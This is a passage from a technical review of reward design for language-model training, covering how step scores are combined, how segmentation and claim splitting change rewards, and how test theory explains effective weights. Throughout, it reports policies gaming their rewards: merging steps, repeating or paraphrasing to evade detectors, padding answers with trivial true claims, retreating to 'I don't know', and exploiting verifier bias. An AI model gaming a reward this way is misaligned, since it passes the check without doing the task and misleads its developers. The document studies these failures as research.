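Another hack came from the baseline, an average reward that the algorithm subtracts. Subtracting it from every step penalized solutions with more steps, as it did for Rahman and colleagues. The reward model started a new step at each blank line, so the policy stopped writing blank lines and put the whole solution into one long step. PURE avoids this penalty by calculating the baseline per token and dividing by a fixed maximum length.

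The mixed reward could fail too. In a run with doubled process rewards, training collapsed at step 365, five updates after the policy began producing long, repetitive solutions. The answer checker accepted these solutions because they still ended in the right answer, and the minimum couldn't penalize them because repeating an acceptable step leaves the lowest score unchanged. The team tried giving no credit to answers that a repetition detector flagged, but the policy switched to near-synonyms that the detector missed.

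### Which rule selects best

Training runs are expensive, so most comparisons of these rules use best-of-N instead. Researchers haven't settled on one rule. Jia and colleagues used the product for reward models trained to classify steps as right or wrong and the minimum for those that output other kinds of scores. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) used the last step's score.

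The broadest comparison is by Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, whose model reads each solution both forwards and backwards. They tested four rules with three sizes of reward model, three training objectives, three solution-writing models and two benchmarks. Averaged over all of these, and over 8 to 128 candidates per problem, the accuracies were:

| Rule | Average accuracy |
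|---|---|
| Mean | 47.5% |
| Minimum | 47.3% |
| Product | 47.0% |
| Maximum | 45.9% |

The mean's lead over the minimum is too small to matter, and the team chose the minimum because one error invalidates a proof. The maximum came last for seven of the nine pairings of reward model and solution writer, which is unsurprising because a wrong solution usually contains at least one clearly correct step.

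Other studies favor the last step's score. *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) found that it worked best and that the minimum and the product sometimes did worse than a model that scores only the whole output, but the paper gives no figures for the comparison. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared the last step's score with the product on solutions from three language models. The last step's score did better by 0.1 and 1.0 points on two of them and tied on the third.

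Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, preferred the geometric mean for problems with images. Their system reduces a step's reward when the step relies on a doubtful reading of the image. With eight candidates from the smallest model they used to write solutions, the geometric mean reached 41.7%, scoring a solution by how far it gets before its first error reached 41.3%, and the share of correct steps reached 41.0%. A single attempt reached 32.8%. The share of correct steps counts only whether each reward is positive, so reductions in size don't affect it, which may explain part of the geometric mean's lead. The study didn't test the plain minimum, product or maximum.

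Two rules can be almost equally accurate and still choose different solutions. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) kept the candidates and step scores fixed and changed only the rule. With a reward model from Alibaba's Qwen team, the product and the geometric mean each chose a correct answer on 447 of 500 grade-school problems. On 500 harder problems, they were correct on 372 and 369, respectively. Yet they chose different solutions on 121 of the easier problems and 216 of the harder ones, and usually both solutions were correct.

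Zheng also deleted a necessary step from one solution, left its final answer in place and returned it to the pool of 32. Across seven reward models and two benchmarks, this changed the product's choice more often than the geometric mean's, by 9.6 percentage points on average. In nearly all of the cases, the analysis could rule out the removal of the original winner as the cause, and in those cases every changed choice went to the solution with the missing step. The formula predicts this, because deleting a step removes a factor below 1 and so tends to raise the product. The difference was as large as 27 points for one reward model but only 1 to 2 points for Qwen's, where there were too few cases to rule out chance. The size of the risk therefore depends heavily on the reward model.

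### How the labels decide which rule works

Some of these disagreements come from what the step scores mean. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the Qwen team compared two kinds of step label. For the first, a human or a language model judges whether a step is correct. The second, which Gao and colleagues used, comes from Monte Carlo estimation, a cheaper method that tests whether continuations from a step reach the right answer. A reward model trained on Monte Carlo labels therefore predicts whether the solution will reach the right answer rather than whether the current step is correct.

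Suppose two four-step solutions receive these made-up Monte Carlo scores:

| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.50, 0.60, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| D | 0.90, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

C starts with poor prospects and finishes with a 95% chance of being right, while D gets worse as it goes. C is the better choice because the last score already reflects the earlier steps. The minimum and the product both rank D higher, because C's early uncertainty still lowers its reward after C has resolved it. If the same numbers were probabilities that each step is correct, the 0.50 would mark a likely error that later steps can't undo, and D would be the better choice.

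The Qwen team's results follow this pattern. For reward models trained on Monte Carlo labels, selecting responses by the last step's score worked clearly better than using the minimum or the product. For models trained on human labels or a language model's judgments, the minimum and the product worked better. Zhang, Gao and colleagues used Monte Carlo labels but didn't test the last step's score, so they may have left out the best rule for their reward model.

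*SPARE* fits the pattern less well. Its labels come from a language model that compares each step with a reference solution, so the minimum or the product should have worked well. One possible reason is that the grader also marks a step wrong when the step carries forward an earlier mistake. The last step's score would then contain information about the whole solution, much as a Monte Carlo score does.

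The Qwen team also found that in four publicly available reward models, the final step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. For those solutions, the minimum equals the last step's score. This may help explain why the rules often perform so similarly. It also means that a seemingly strict check on every step can amount to a check on the final answer.

Best-of-N accuracy itself is a poor test of whether a reward model notices bad steps, because it counts only final answers. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues compared the label types on selection and on finding the first wrong step in a solution:

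| Source of step labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | Error-finding score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Humans | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two rankings are exact opposites, but the differences in selection are small and the human-labeled dataset was less than a third the size of the others. Accepting a flawed argument does not lower a model's best-of-N score if the answer is right, so comparing rules by best-of-N also misses these errors.

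### Why a rule can survive selection and fail in training

The mean did as well as the minimum when Zhang, Gao and colleagues used it to select solutions, but in PROSE, a policy trained on it ended up less accurate than before training. The two experiments used different subjects and reward models, so the rule may not explain the whole difference, though there are good reasons to expect a gap.

In best-of-N, the candidates come from a model that was not trained on the rule. A wrong solution padded with fifty easy steps would win under the mean, but such a model rarely writes one. If it writes some degenerate reply once in a million attempts, the chance of finding that reply among 1,860 candidates is below 0.2%. During training, however, once a degenerate reply appears and outscores its group, the update makes it more likely, so it appears in more groups and becomes more likely still. In this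 way, "Thank you." can go from a very rare reply to the policy's standard answer.

Unlike selection, training also requires deciding which steps to credit. In PURE's nine-step example, selection would only compare the summed total of 2.54 with other solutions' totals. During training, the same sum pushes the policy to plan more and calculate less.

The gap is one of degree, because extra candidates can also lower accuracy under a weak reward model, as Qiu and colleagues found. One of Zhang, Gao and colleagues' forward-reading baselines chose correctly on 43.6% of problems with 8 candidates but only 29.5% with 128, even though it used the minimum. A developer who plans to train on a rule can therefore get some evidence about it by raising N and checking whether accuracy falls, but a good result at N = 8 is little evidence of what a policy will find after hundreds of updates.

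### The costs of strictness

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which a strict rule gives every output zero, and long outputs can make such groups common. Suppose each of 20 segments passes independently with probability 0.8, and the reward is 1 only if all of them pass. About 1.2% of outputs then succeed, and every output fails in 91% of groups of eight. If each segment passes with probability 0.95, only about 3% of groups fail completely, so a rule that is useless early in training can become workable as the policy improves. Graded segment scores help because two outputs rarely have the same minimum, though the policy then learns only from differences between their worst segments.

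The minimum also does not reward partial repair. Suppose an answer has six segments scored 0.1 and four scored 0.9. If the policy raises five of the six low scores to 0.9, the mean rises from 0.42 to 0.82, but the minimum stays at 0.1 until the policy fixes the last one. The product rises from less than one in a million to 0.039, but both versions look almost equally bad next to an output with a product of 0.3.

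Softening the minimum restores some credit, but how much depends on the temperature. With PURE's formula at T = 0.1, the five repairs raise the reward only from 0.100 to 0.102. At T = 1 they raise it from 0.28 to 0.74, but good segments can then offset bad ones again. In PURE's test on Qwen2.5-7B, T = 0.1 gave an average accuracy of 45.6%, and both 0.01 and 1 gave 42.8%. This suggests a rule can be too strict as well as too lenient, but the evidence is weak because much of the difference comes from a few problems on two small benchmarks.

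Finally, a strict rule makes the reward depend heavily on one judgment. If a judge mistakenly gives 0.1 to a sound segment in a ten-segment answer whose other segments score 0.9, the mean falls by 0.08 and the minimum by 0.8. Longer outputs give the judge more chances to make such a mistake, so noise alone lowers the minimum as length grows. Under PURE's exact minimum, every step before the misjudged one also receives the same low return. A policy can avoid that risk by leaving out anything the judge might misread, including difficult steps that the answer needs.

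## Who decides what counts as a segment: factual claims and step boundaries

In the comparisons so far, the segments were given. But the same output can earn very different rewards depending on where it is divided into segments for the judge to score. The policy often controls this division, because it writes the line breaks that separate steps and chooses which factual claims to make.

### One text, several cuts

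The table starts with answer B, with its harmful segment scored at 0.1, and varies only the segment boundaries. We assume that each half of a split segment keeps the original score and that a merged segment gets the average of its parts.

| How the text is cut | Segments | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 10 | 8.2 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.039 |
| Each good segment cut in two | 19 | 16.3 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.015 |
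| Harmful segment cut in two | 11 | 8.3 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| Harmful segment merged with a good one | 9 | 7.7 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.215 |
| Everything in one segment | 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

When the reward is the mean of the segment scores, splitting the good material raises it as much as writing nine more good segments would, even though splitting adds no text. Splitting the harmful passage lowers it. A policy trained on this reward therefore scores highest when it presents its strong material in many short pieces and its weak material in a few long ones.

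Splitting has no effect on the minimum, but merging raises it from 0.10 to 0.50. The size of the increase depends on how the judge effectively combines the sentences within a segment. If the judge scored a passage by its worst sentence, the merged segment would still get 0.10 and the minimum wouldn't change. A strict rule across segments therefore becomes more lenient when the judge is lenient within them. When the whole text is one segment, every rule returns the judge's score.

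### Step boundaries

According to *PDCR* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, reasoning is most often split into steps at line breaks or sentence-ending punctuation, both of which the policy writes. In other systems, the policy marks the steps explicitly. Rahman and colleagues first used 113,000 worked solutions to train their policy to put each step between tags, which later let it choose its own number of steps. The policy in *Stop Summation* only had to leave out line breaks to turn a solution into one long step.

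Mechanical cuts can also cause scoring errors when no policy exploits them. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that the field has no principled way to tell where one thought ends and the next begins, and that reward models sometimes give a valid step a low score because the cut fell in an awkward place. These errors matter most when local scores are combined by taking the minimum, because a single low score then sets the score for the whole response.

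*PRPO* (2026) cuts the output where the policy is most uncertain about the next token, rather than at line breaks or tags. It uses a preset number of the sharpest peaks in uncertainty and keeps the cuts a minimum distance apart. The policy can't add segments by adding line breaks, but longer outputs have longer segments, so a bad sentence shares its segment with more good ones. Training can also change the policy's uncertainty. The paper reports that the peaks become more pronounced during training rather than fading, but this doesn't rule out that a policy could learn to produce them where they help its score.

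### Scoring an answer by its claims

For factual answers, the usual segment is a single claim. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the procedure that most later work follows. A language model breaks an answer into short statements that each hold one piece of information. A checker then compares every statement with a trusted source such as Wikipedia. If the source supports S of the T claims, the score is

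factual precision = S / T

This is a mean of ones and zeros. Min and colleagues used units smaller than a sentence because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. They rejected all-or-nothing scoring because it gives zero both to a biography that is two-thirds right and to one that is one-tenth right. This reasoning is sensible for measurement, where the aim is to tell models apart, but a reward also has to stay reliable when a policy is trained to increase it.

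A text's factual precision score also depends on how the text is divided into claims. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) uses the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher. If the sentence is divided into "a French mathematician" and "a philosopher and food critic", it scores 0 out of 2, because each claim contains an error. If it is divided into four claims, it scores 2 out of 4, because "mathematician" and "philosopher" are now judged separately from the errors. On one set of model-written biographies, the coarsest of the paper's six methods found 20 valid claims per biography and the finest found 42, and the biographies' factual precision changed with the method. Finer division isn't always better, because a very small claim can lose the context that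 a checker needs. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) concludes that neither extreme is ideal.

The policy doesn't control the claim extractor, but it does control which claims there are to extract. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and eight are true:

| Version of the answer | Supported / total | Precision | All-or-nothing | F1@10 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 / 10 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
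| Ten trivial true claims added | 18 / 20 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Two false claims deleted | 8 / 8 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Only one true claim kept | 1 / 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Adding ten trivial claims raises precision half as much as removing both errors. An all-or-nothing rule gives no credit for the trivial claims, but neither rule distinguishes the corrected answer from one that makes a single safe claim. Min and colleagues acknowledged that their score does not measure what an answer leaves out. They also found that facts late in a biography were more often wrong, so a model can raise its precision by stopping early. The last two columns use a measure that also includes recall.

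### Trivial and repeated claims

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed how easy it is to inflate factual precision. They fine-tuned a small Mistral model in two ways, once to fill biographies with obvious facts and once to repeat easy facts in different words. They then scored the results with and without a filter of their own:

| Biographies | Factual precision | With the filter |
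|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |

GPT-2, a far weaker model, reached 82.2% with obvious facts, and the filter cut that to 0.7%.

The filter sits between the claim extractor and the checker. It starts from a list of near-certainties such as "X is a person" and "X exists", and gives each claim a weight of −log P, where P is the claim's estimated probability given that list, so obvious claims get almost no weight. Claims from sentences that a model classifies as irrelevant get a weight of zero. The filter then keeps the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another, so paraphrasing a claim adds nothing.

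Filtering worked against both tricks in every domain Jiang and colleagues tested, but it also lowered the scores of normal medical answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. The study didn't train a policy against the filtered score, so it doesn't show what other tricks a policy would learn.

Filler can be informative but off topic. FActScore's original human scoring counted irrelevant facts against the model, but the automated version checks only whether facts are supported. VeriScore, a later measure that checks claims against web search results, also credits true claims that don't address the question. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general questions. These drops are upper limits, since human annotators agreed with only 55% of the removals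 they checked.

Newer rewards build in similar filters. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a medical model, groups claims with the same meaning and scores one representative of each group. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) requires every unit of a response to be correct and necessary, and uses the question's rubric to measure necessity. Necessity is harder to satisfy with filler, because a claim can be true, new and on topic without helping to answer the question.

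### Adding recall

To stop answers from shrinking, evaluators often use F1@K. It sets a number K of supported claims that counts as complete, defines recall as S / K with a cap at 1, and takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall. As long as S is no greater than K, this simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (T + K)

The formula has the same shape as the reward that stabilised training in *ASTRA*, with claims in place of tool calls. It lowers the score of a one-claim answer to 0.18 at K = 10. Amatya and colleagues observed answers this short from a model trained on short answers, which made 0.6 claims on average when asked for biographies. Its precision was the highest of the six models they compared, at 0.374, but its recall was 0.019, against 0.472 for the untrained model.

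But F1@K does not stop padding. In the worked example, adding trivial claims raises the score more than deleting the errors does at both values of K. F1@K also rewards guessing. Precision is a mean, so an extra claim raises expected precision only if its chance of being true exceeds the current precision, which is 0.8 in the original answer. Under F1@K, the threshold is only half the current score while the answer has fewer than K true claims. With K = 10, adding a claim with a 45% chance of being true raises the expected score, even though the claim is probably false.

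A large K lowers the threshold further. FactAlign, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, trained on F1@100. For an answer with 20 supported claims out of 25, adding any claim with more than a 16% chance of being true would raise the expected score. K is usually the median number of claims in a pool of model answers, so it depends on which models are in the pool. Changing the pool moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

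### Training on graded factuality

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, called K semi-arbitrary and rewarded the number of supported claims directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a variant of GRPO on

reward = S / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's, otherwise 0)

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, so a single true claim scores 0.5 instead of 1, and ten true claims score 0.91. The second term rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep answers relevant. The team added the third term after an early model, asked who Leon Wildes was, replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

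They varied the weights and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often a stronger judge preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision + detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
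| Precision + relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Without the relevance term, the detail bonus improved both precision and the number of supported claims. A developer who tracked only those two numbers would have chosen this version, even though the judge preferred its answers least. The model had added general true statements that had little to do with the question. The relevance term fixed this, but precision was 1.6 points lower than when precision alone was rewarded.

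Amatya and colleagues couldn't reproduce these gains. In their run, precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. But they used a tenth of the original training steps and updated only a small add-on to the model, so their result is weak evidence about the full method. They also found that the reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims in an answer. The policy doesn't seem to have learned to exploit this, since in their results removing irrelevant claims lowered the number of supported claims per biography by 1.1 for the trained model and 1.4 for the untrained one.

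### Training on all-or-nothing factuality

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, did away with claims altogether. A verifier model reads the whole answer next to retrieved web documents and gives it 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. Since there is only one segment, the policy can't gain by splitting or merging. Skipping the claim extractor also made scoring two to four times faster. The team compared this reward with VeriScore's graded one on two sizes of Qwen3:

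| Model and reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Graded | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| All-or-nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| Graded | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 | 57.5 |
| All-or-nothing | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 | 58.2 |

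The two rewards differ most clearly in their side effects on AlpacaEval, in which a model judges answers to open-ended instructions. The larger model lost 12.5 points on it under the graded reward and less than one point under the all-or-nothing reward. Mathematics and coding scores hardly changed under either.

The all-or-nothing reward made answers shorter. Biographies by the larger model went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly everything the model dropped was false. In short answers, much of the improvement came from saying "I don't know", which contradicts no document and so earns a reward of 1. The model did this on 55% of questions in PopQA, a trivia test. When it had to answer every question, it was as accurate as before training, so training hadn't removed that knowledge.

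It is harder to say how much of this is due to the all-or-nothing rule, because the two rewards also check different things. VeriScore requires evidence for each claim, while the verifier only looks for contradictions. The graded baseline also seems to have been VeriScore alone, without the relevance term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues needed to keep their win rate up. The best evidence comes from a variant in which the same verifier rated the whole answer from 0 to 10. The policy exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles, which suggests that graded scores are part of the problem. But making a score binary wasn't enough by itself, since a version that gave 1 whenever VeriScore exceeded 0.5 still hurt answer quality.

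The reward also had to be combined with GRPO's optional penalty for drifting away from the untrained model. When the team set this penalty too low in one test, the policy learned to give very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this.

### Paying for what an answer should contain

Later work, such as *Only Say What You Know* (2026), uses both 2025 rewards as baselines. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked at the shrinking more closely. For every question, language models wrote a checklist of points that a good answer should cover. The team then trained two small models with several rewards, including an all-or-nothing reward that gives 1 only if every factual sentence has support. "Detail" and "relevance" below work much as they do in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' formula.

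| Model and reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist coverage | Claims per answer | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Support + detail + relevance | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 20.6% |
| Support + checklist + relevance | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |
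| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, untrained | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 | 4.6% |
| Support only | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 | 1.6% |
| Support + detail + relevance | 49.6% | 22.3% | 8.9 | 2.4% |
| Support + checklist + relevance | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 | 5.8% |
| Checklist only | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 | 5.6% |

Rewarding support alone roughly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers covered less of what the question called for. In early runs on the DeepSeek model, the answers became much shorter within a few training steps, so the team had to add a penalty for very short ones.

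This seems to conflict with the previous experiment, where an all-or-nothing reward kept the useful content. Both teams trained Qwen3-4B, so the choice of model doesn't explain the difference, but the standard of proof may. The judge in Wang, Yang and colleagues' study had to mark a factual sentence as unsupported unless it found a clear supporting excerpt, so an answer could lose its whole reward because of a true sentence. The previous experiment's verifier looked only for contradictions, so it let such sentences pass. Neither team tested this explanation directly, and differences in the drift penalty could also have contributed.

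The checklist differs from a detail bonus because it specifies the missing content, so trivial facts don't earn credit. The combined reward is a weighted sum of support (0.5), the checklist (0.4) and relevance (0.1), so an answer with one unsupported sentence can still earn half the maximum. This was the only reward that improved both support and creative writing over the untrained version of each model. However, it was less strict than rewarding support alone. With the combined reward, 73% of Qwen3-4B's answers still contained at least one unsupported sentence, compared with 59% when only support was rewarded.

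## What test theory says about weights and reliability in combined scores

The weights that Wang, Yang and colleagues assigned to support, the checklist and relevance are nominal weights, meaning the numbers a designer chooses. They only partly determine how much each component affects which answers get higher rewards. If every answer to a question earned the same relevance score, relevance couldn't affect which answer ranked first, whatever its weight. Examiners face the same problem when they combine essays with multiple-choice questions, and researchers in test theory, the statistics of educational and psychological testing, have studied it for decades.

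### Nominal and effective weights

Suppose a combined score C adds up K components, each multiplied by its nominal weight:

C = w₁x₁ + … + w_K x_K

The effective weight of component *k* is

w_k × Cov(x_k, C) / Var(C)

The variance measures how much the combined score differs between outputs, and the covariance measures how much the component and the combined score vary together. The effective weights add up to 1, so each one gives a component's share of the total variance. Correlated components share some of that variance, and the formula splits the shared part evenly between them by convention. Carlson (2014) shows in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish* that a component's own contribution is unambiguously defined only if the components are uncorrelated.

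When a designer simply adds scores up, the components' ranges and variances set the weights implicitly, as Childs, Elgie and colleagues (2004) point out in *IRT-Linked Standard Errors of Weighted Composites*. Explicit weights often make little difference to the combined score. When the team reweighted the three parts of a mathematics test in several ways, every version correlated at 0.97 or higher with the unweighted total. They cite a 1970 review by Wang and Stanley, which found that weights matter most when a score has only a few, nearly unrelated components. A reward that combines style, accuracy and safety is closer to that case than a mathematics test is.

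*Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2016) analyzes an exam with 100 multiple-choice questions and four free-response questions. The designer wants the multiple-choice part to count for 60% of the points. Brennan calculates effective weights separately for true variance, which comes from real differences between students, and for error variance, which comes from chance factors such as which questions were on the exam.

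| | Multiple choice | Free response |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal weight | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Share of true variance | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Share of error variance | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The parts of the test contribute to true variance in almost the intended balance, but the free-response part contributes two thirds of the error, because luck averages out much better over a hundred questions than over four.

### Reliability and validity

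Reliability is the share of a score's variance that reflects real differences rather than measurement error. In Brennan's example, reliability is 0.938 for the multiple-choice part, 0.793 for the free-response part and 0.935 for the combined score. Adding the free-response questions makes the score slightly less reliable. Examiners include them anyway because they also care about validity, which is how well a score measures what it is meant to measure.

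Kane and Case, in *The Reliability and Validity of Weighted Composite Scores*, studied how the two relate. They found that extra weight on the more reliable of two scores tends to raise reliability and, up to a point, validity, but that too much extra weight can lower validity. Brennan's figures behave the same way if the target is a 60:40 mix of students' true scores on the two parts:

| Weight on multiple choice | Reliability | Correlation with the target |
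|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.935 | 0.967 |
| 0.8 | 0.949 | 0.973 |
| 1.0 | 0.938 | 0.962 |

A designer who looked only at reliability would prefer dropping the free-response part to giving it 40% of the weight, but the score would then track the target less well. The loss is small here because true scores on the two parts correlate at 0.96, so either part can largely replace the other. A check for a rare harm may have almost no correlation with the rest of a checklist, in which case the other checks can't replace it.

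### A rare harm in a reliable score

Consider a reward that averages ten independent pass-fail criteria. Responses pass nine of them half the time. The tenth checks for a serious harm, and responses fail it 1% of the time. A criterion with pass rate *p* has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for each ordinary criterion and 0.0099 for the harm criterion. Because the criteria are independent, their variances add up:

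effective weight of the harm criterion = 0.0099 / (9 × 0.25 + 0.0099) ≈ 0.0044

The criterion has a nominal weight of 10% but supplies only about 0.4% of the variance.

The total can therefore be highly reliable even if the harm verdicts are worthless. Brennan's formula for the reliability of a combined score is 1 minus the ratio of the components' summed error variance to the total variance. Suppose a judge scores each ordinary criterion with a reliability of 0.95. If it also detects harm perfectly, the total has a reliability of 0.950. If it flags a random 1% of responses as harmful, the total has a reliability of 0.946. A developer who saw only these two figures would have no reason to suspect the judge that flags at random.

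Even when every harm verdict is correct, the total score is a weak indicator of harm. A response with 5 points out of 10 has a 1% chance of being harmful, the same as an unscored response. A response with 7 points has a 0.4% chance. A harmful response outscores a randomly chosen harmless one 24% of the time and ties with it 17% of the time.

"Reliable" here means that a second scoring would give nearly the same totals. Evaluators often report internal consistency instead, which measures how far the items on a checklist agree with one another. In this example, internal consistency would be near zero because the criteria are unrelated. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that it reveals little about a judge. When Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-item checklists, its verdicts had an internal consistency of 0.522, while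 error-free verdicts on the same answers had 0.523. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, internal consistency ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how widely the answers varied in quality.

Zhu recommends reporting the judge's false acceptances and false rejections for each checklist item, measured against correct labels. Haiku credited answers with 10.4% of the elements they lacked but rejected only 0.1% of those they contained. A judge that was equally lenient on the harm criterion would miss about one harm in ten. Since only 1% of responses are harmful, this would add about one error per thousand verdicts on that criterion, too few to notice in an overall accuracy figure.

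The designer could raise the weight of the harm criterion. It would need about five times the weight of each of the other criteria to reach an effective weight of 10%, and a harmful response could still win by passing six more of those other criteria than its rival.

The low effective weight is partly justified, since a criterion that nearly every response passes leaves little to improve. But variance measures only how much outputs differ, and nothing else in the reward reflects how serious a difference is. With equal weights, eliminating the harm would raise the average reward by 0.001, while learning to pass one ordinary criterion every time would raise it by 0.05, fifty times as much.

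### Effective weights in GRPO

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive a similar result for training. When GRPO adds several rewards together, the correlation between one component and the advantage that updates the policy approaches, for large groups,

Cov(R_k, R) / (σ_k × σ)

where R is the total reward, R_k is the component after weighting, and σ and σ_k are their standard deviations. For uncorrelated components, this is the square root of the effective weight. In the ten-criterion example, it is 0.33 for each ordinary criterion and 0.07 for the harm criterion.

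The harm criterion's influence also varies between groups. With eight responses per group, 92% of groups contain no harmful response, so the criterion has no influence on them. When a group contains exactly one, the criterion accounts for roughly 5% of the group's variance.

The team tested the effect of unequal variance by training models to translate English into readable Japanese. The reward was the sum of an automatic accuracy score and a readability score, and the readability score varied more. With ordinary GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. It learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. A separate judge model rated its translations better than the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. By the same measure, ordinary GRPO still improved two other models.

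The proposed remedy, MO-GRPO, standardizes each reward within the group before adding the rewards together, which gives uncorrelated components equal influence. With MO-GRPO, Llama's translations won 68.8% of comparisons, and the other two models also did better than with ordinary GRPO.

Standardizing would also strengthen the signal from a rare harm. If one response in a group of eight is harmful, its standardized harm score is −2.65, whereas failing a criterion that half the group fails gives −1. But a false alarm gets the same score as a real harm. If 1% of responses are harmful, and the judge catches them all but also flags 1% of the safe ones, about half of its flags are false. At that rate, 92% of groups contain no harmful response, and standardizing doesn't help in those groups.

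A component's difficulty can also override its weight. *GDPO* (2026) reports that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often maximizes it regardless of the assigned weights. Making the easy reward conditional on the hard one worked better than increasing the hard one's weight.

### Reward gain imbalance in model judges

A model judge can also introduce unequal weights by being more decisive about some criteria than others. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*. Their judges answer yes or no to whether a response meets a criterion, and the score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". The reward gain of criterion *k* is the difference between its average score on responses that meet it and on those that don't:

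Δ_k = E[score | met] − E[score | not met]

In an average of K criteria, meeting criterion *k* therefore raises the expected reward by Δ_k / K, even though all criteria have the same nominal weight. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9.

To see how this affects rankings, the team split the difference between two responses' rewards exactly into three terms:

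R_i − R_j = B + G + E

- **B**, the base signal, is the average gain times the difference in the number of criteria met, divided by K.
- **G**, the imbalance term, adds (Δ_k − average gain) / K for each criterion that only response *i* meets and subtracts it for each that only *j* meets.
- **E**, the residual, is the remaining noise in the judge's scores.

Suppose three criteria have gains of 10, 10 and 40. Response *i* meets the first two and response *j* meets only the third. The base signal favors *i* by 20/3, but the imbalance term G is −40/3, so *j* ranks first unless noise reverses the order. The imbalance can just as easily help the better response. On PointRubric, a dataset with a correct label for every criterion, Mistral ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when G favored the better response and 86.4% when it favored the worse one.

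The obvious remedy, rescaling every criterion so that all the gains equal 1, made rankings worse in a test that used the correct labels, which a developer normally wouldn't have. The table gives the share of groups ranked entirely correctly. RubricHub-6 is a harder set with six responses per prompt and 16 criteria.

| Judge and dataset | Raw scores | Equal gains | Clipped scores |
|---|---|---|---|
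| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.30% | 70.26% | 77.22% |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.87% | 12.39% | 16.11% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.89% | 79.14% | 85.37% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 36.99% | 21.95% | 42.12% |

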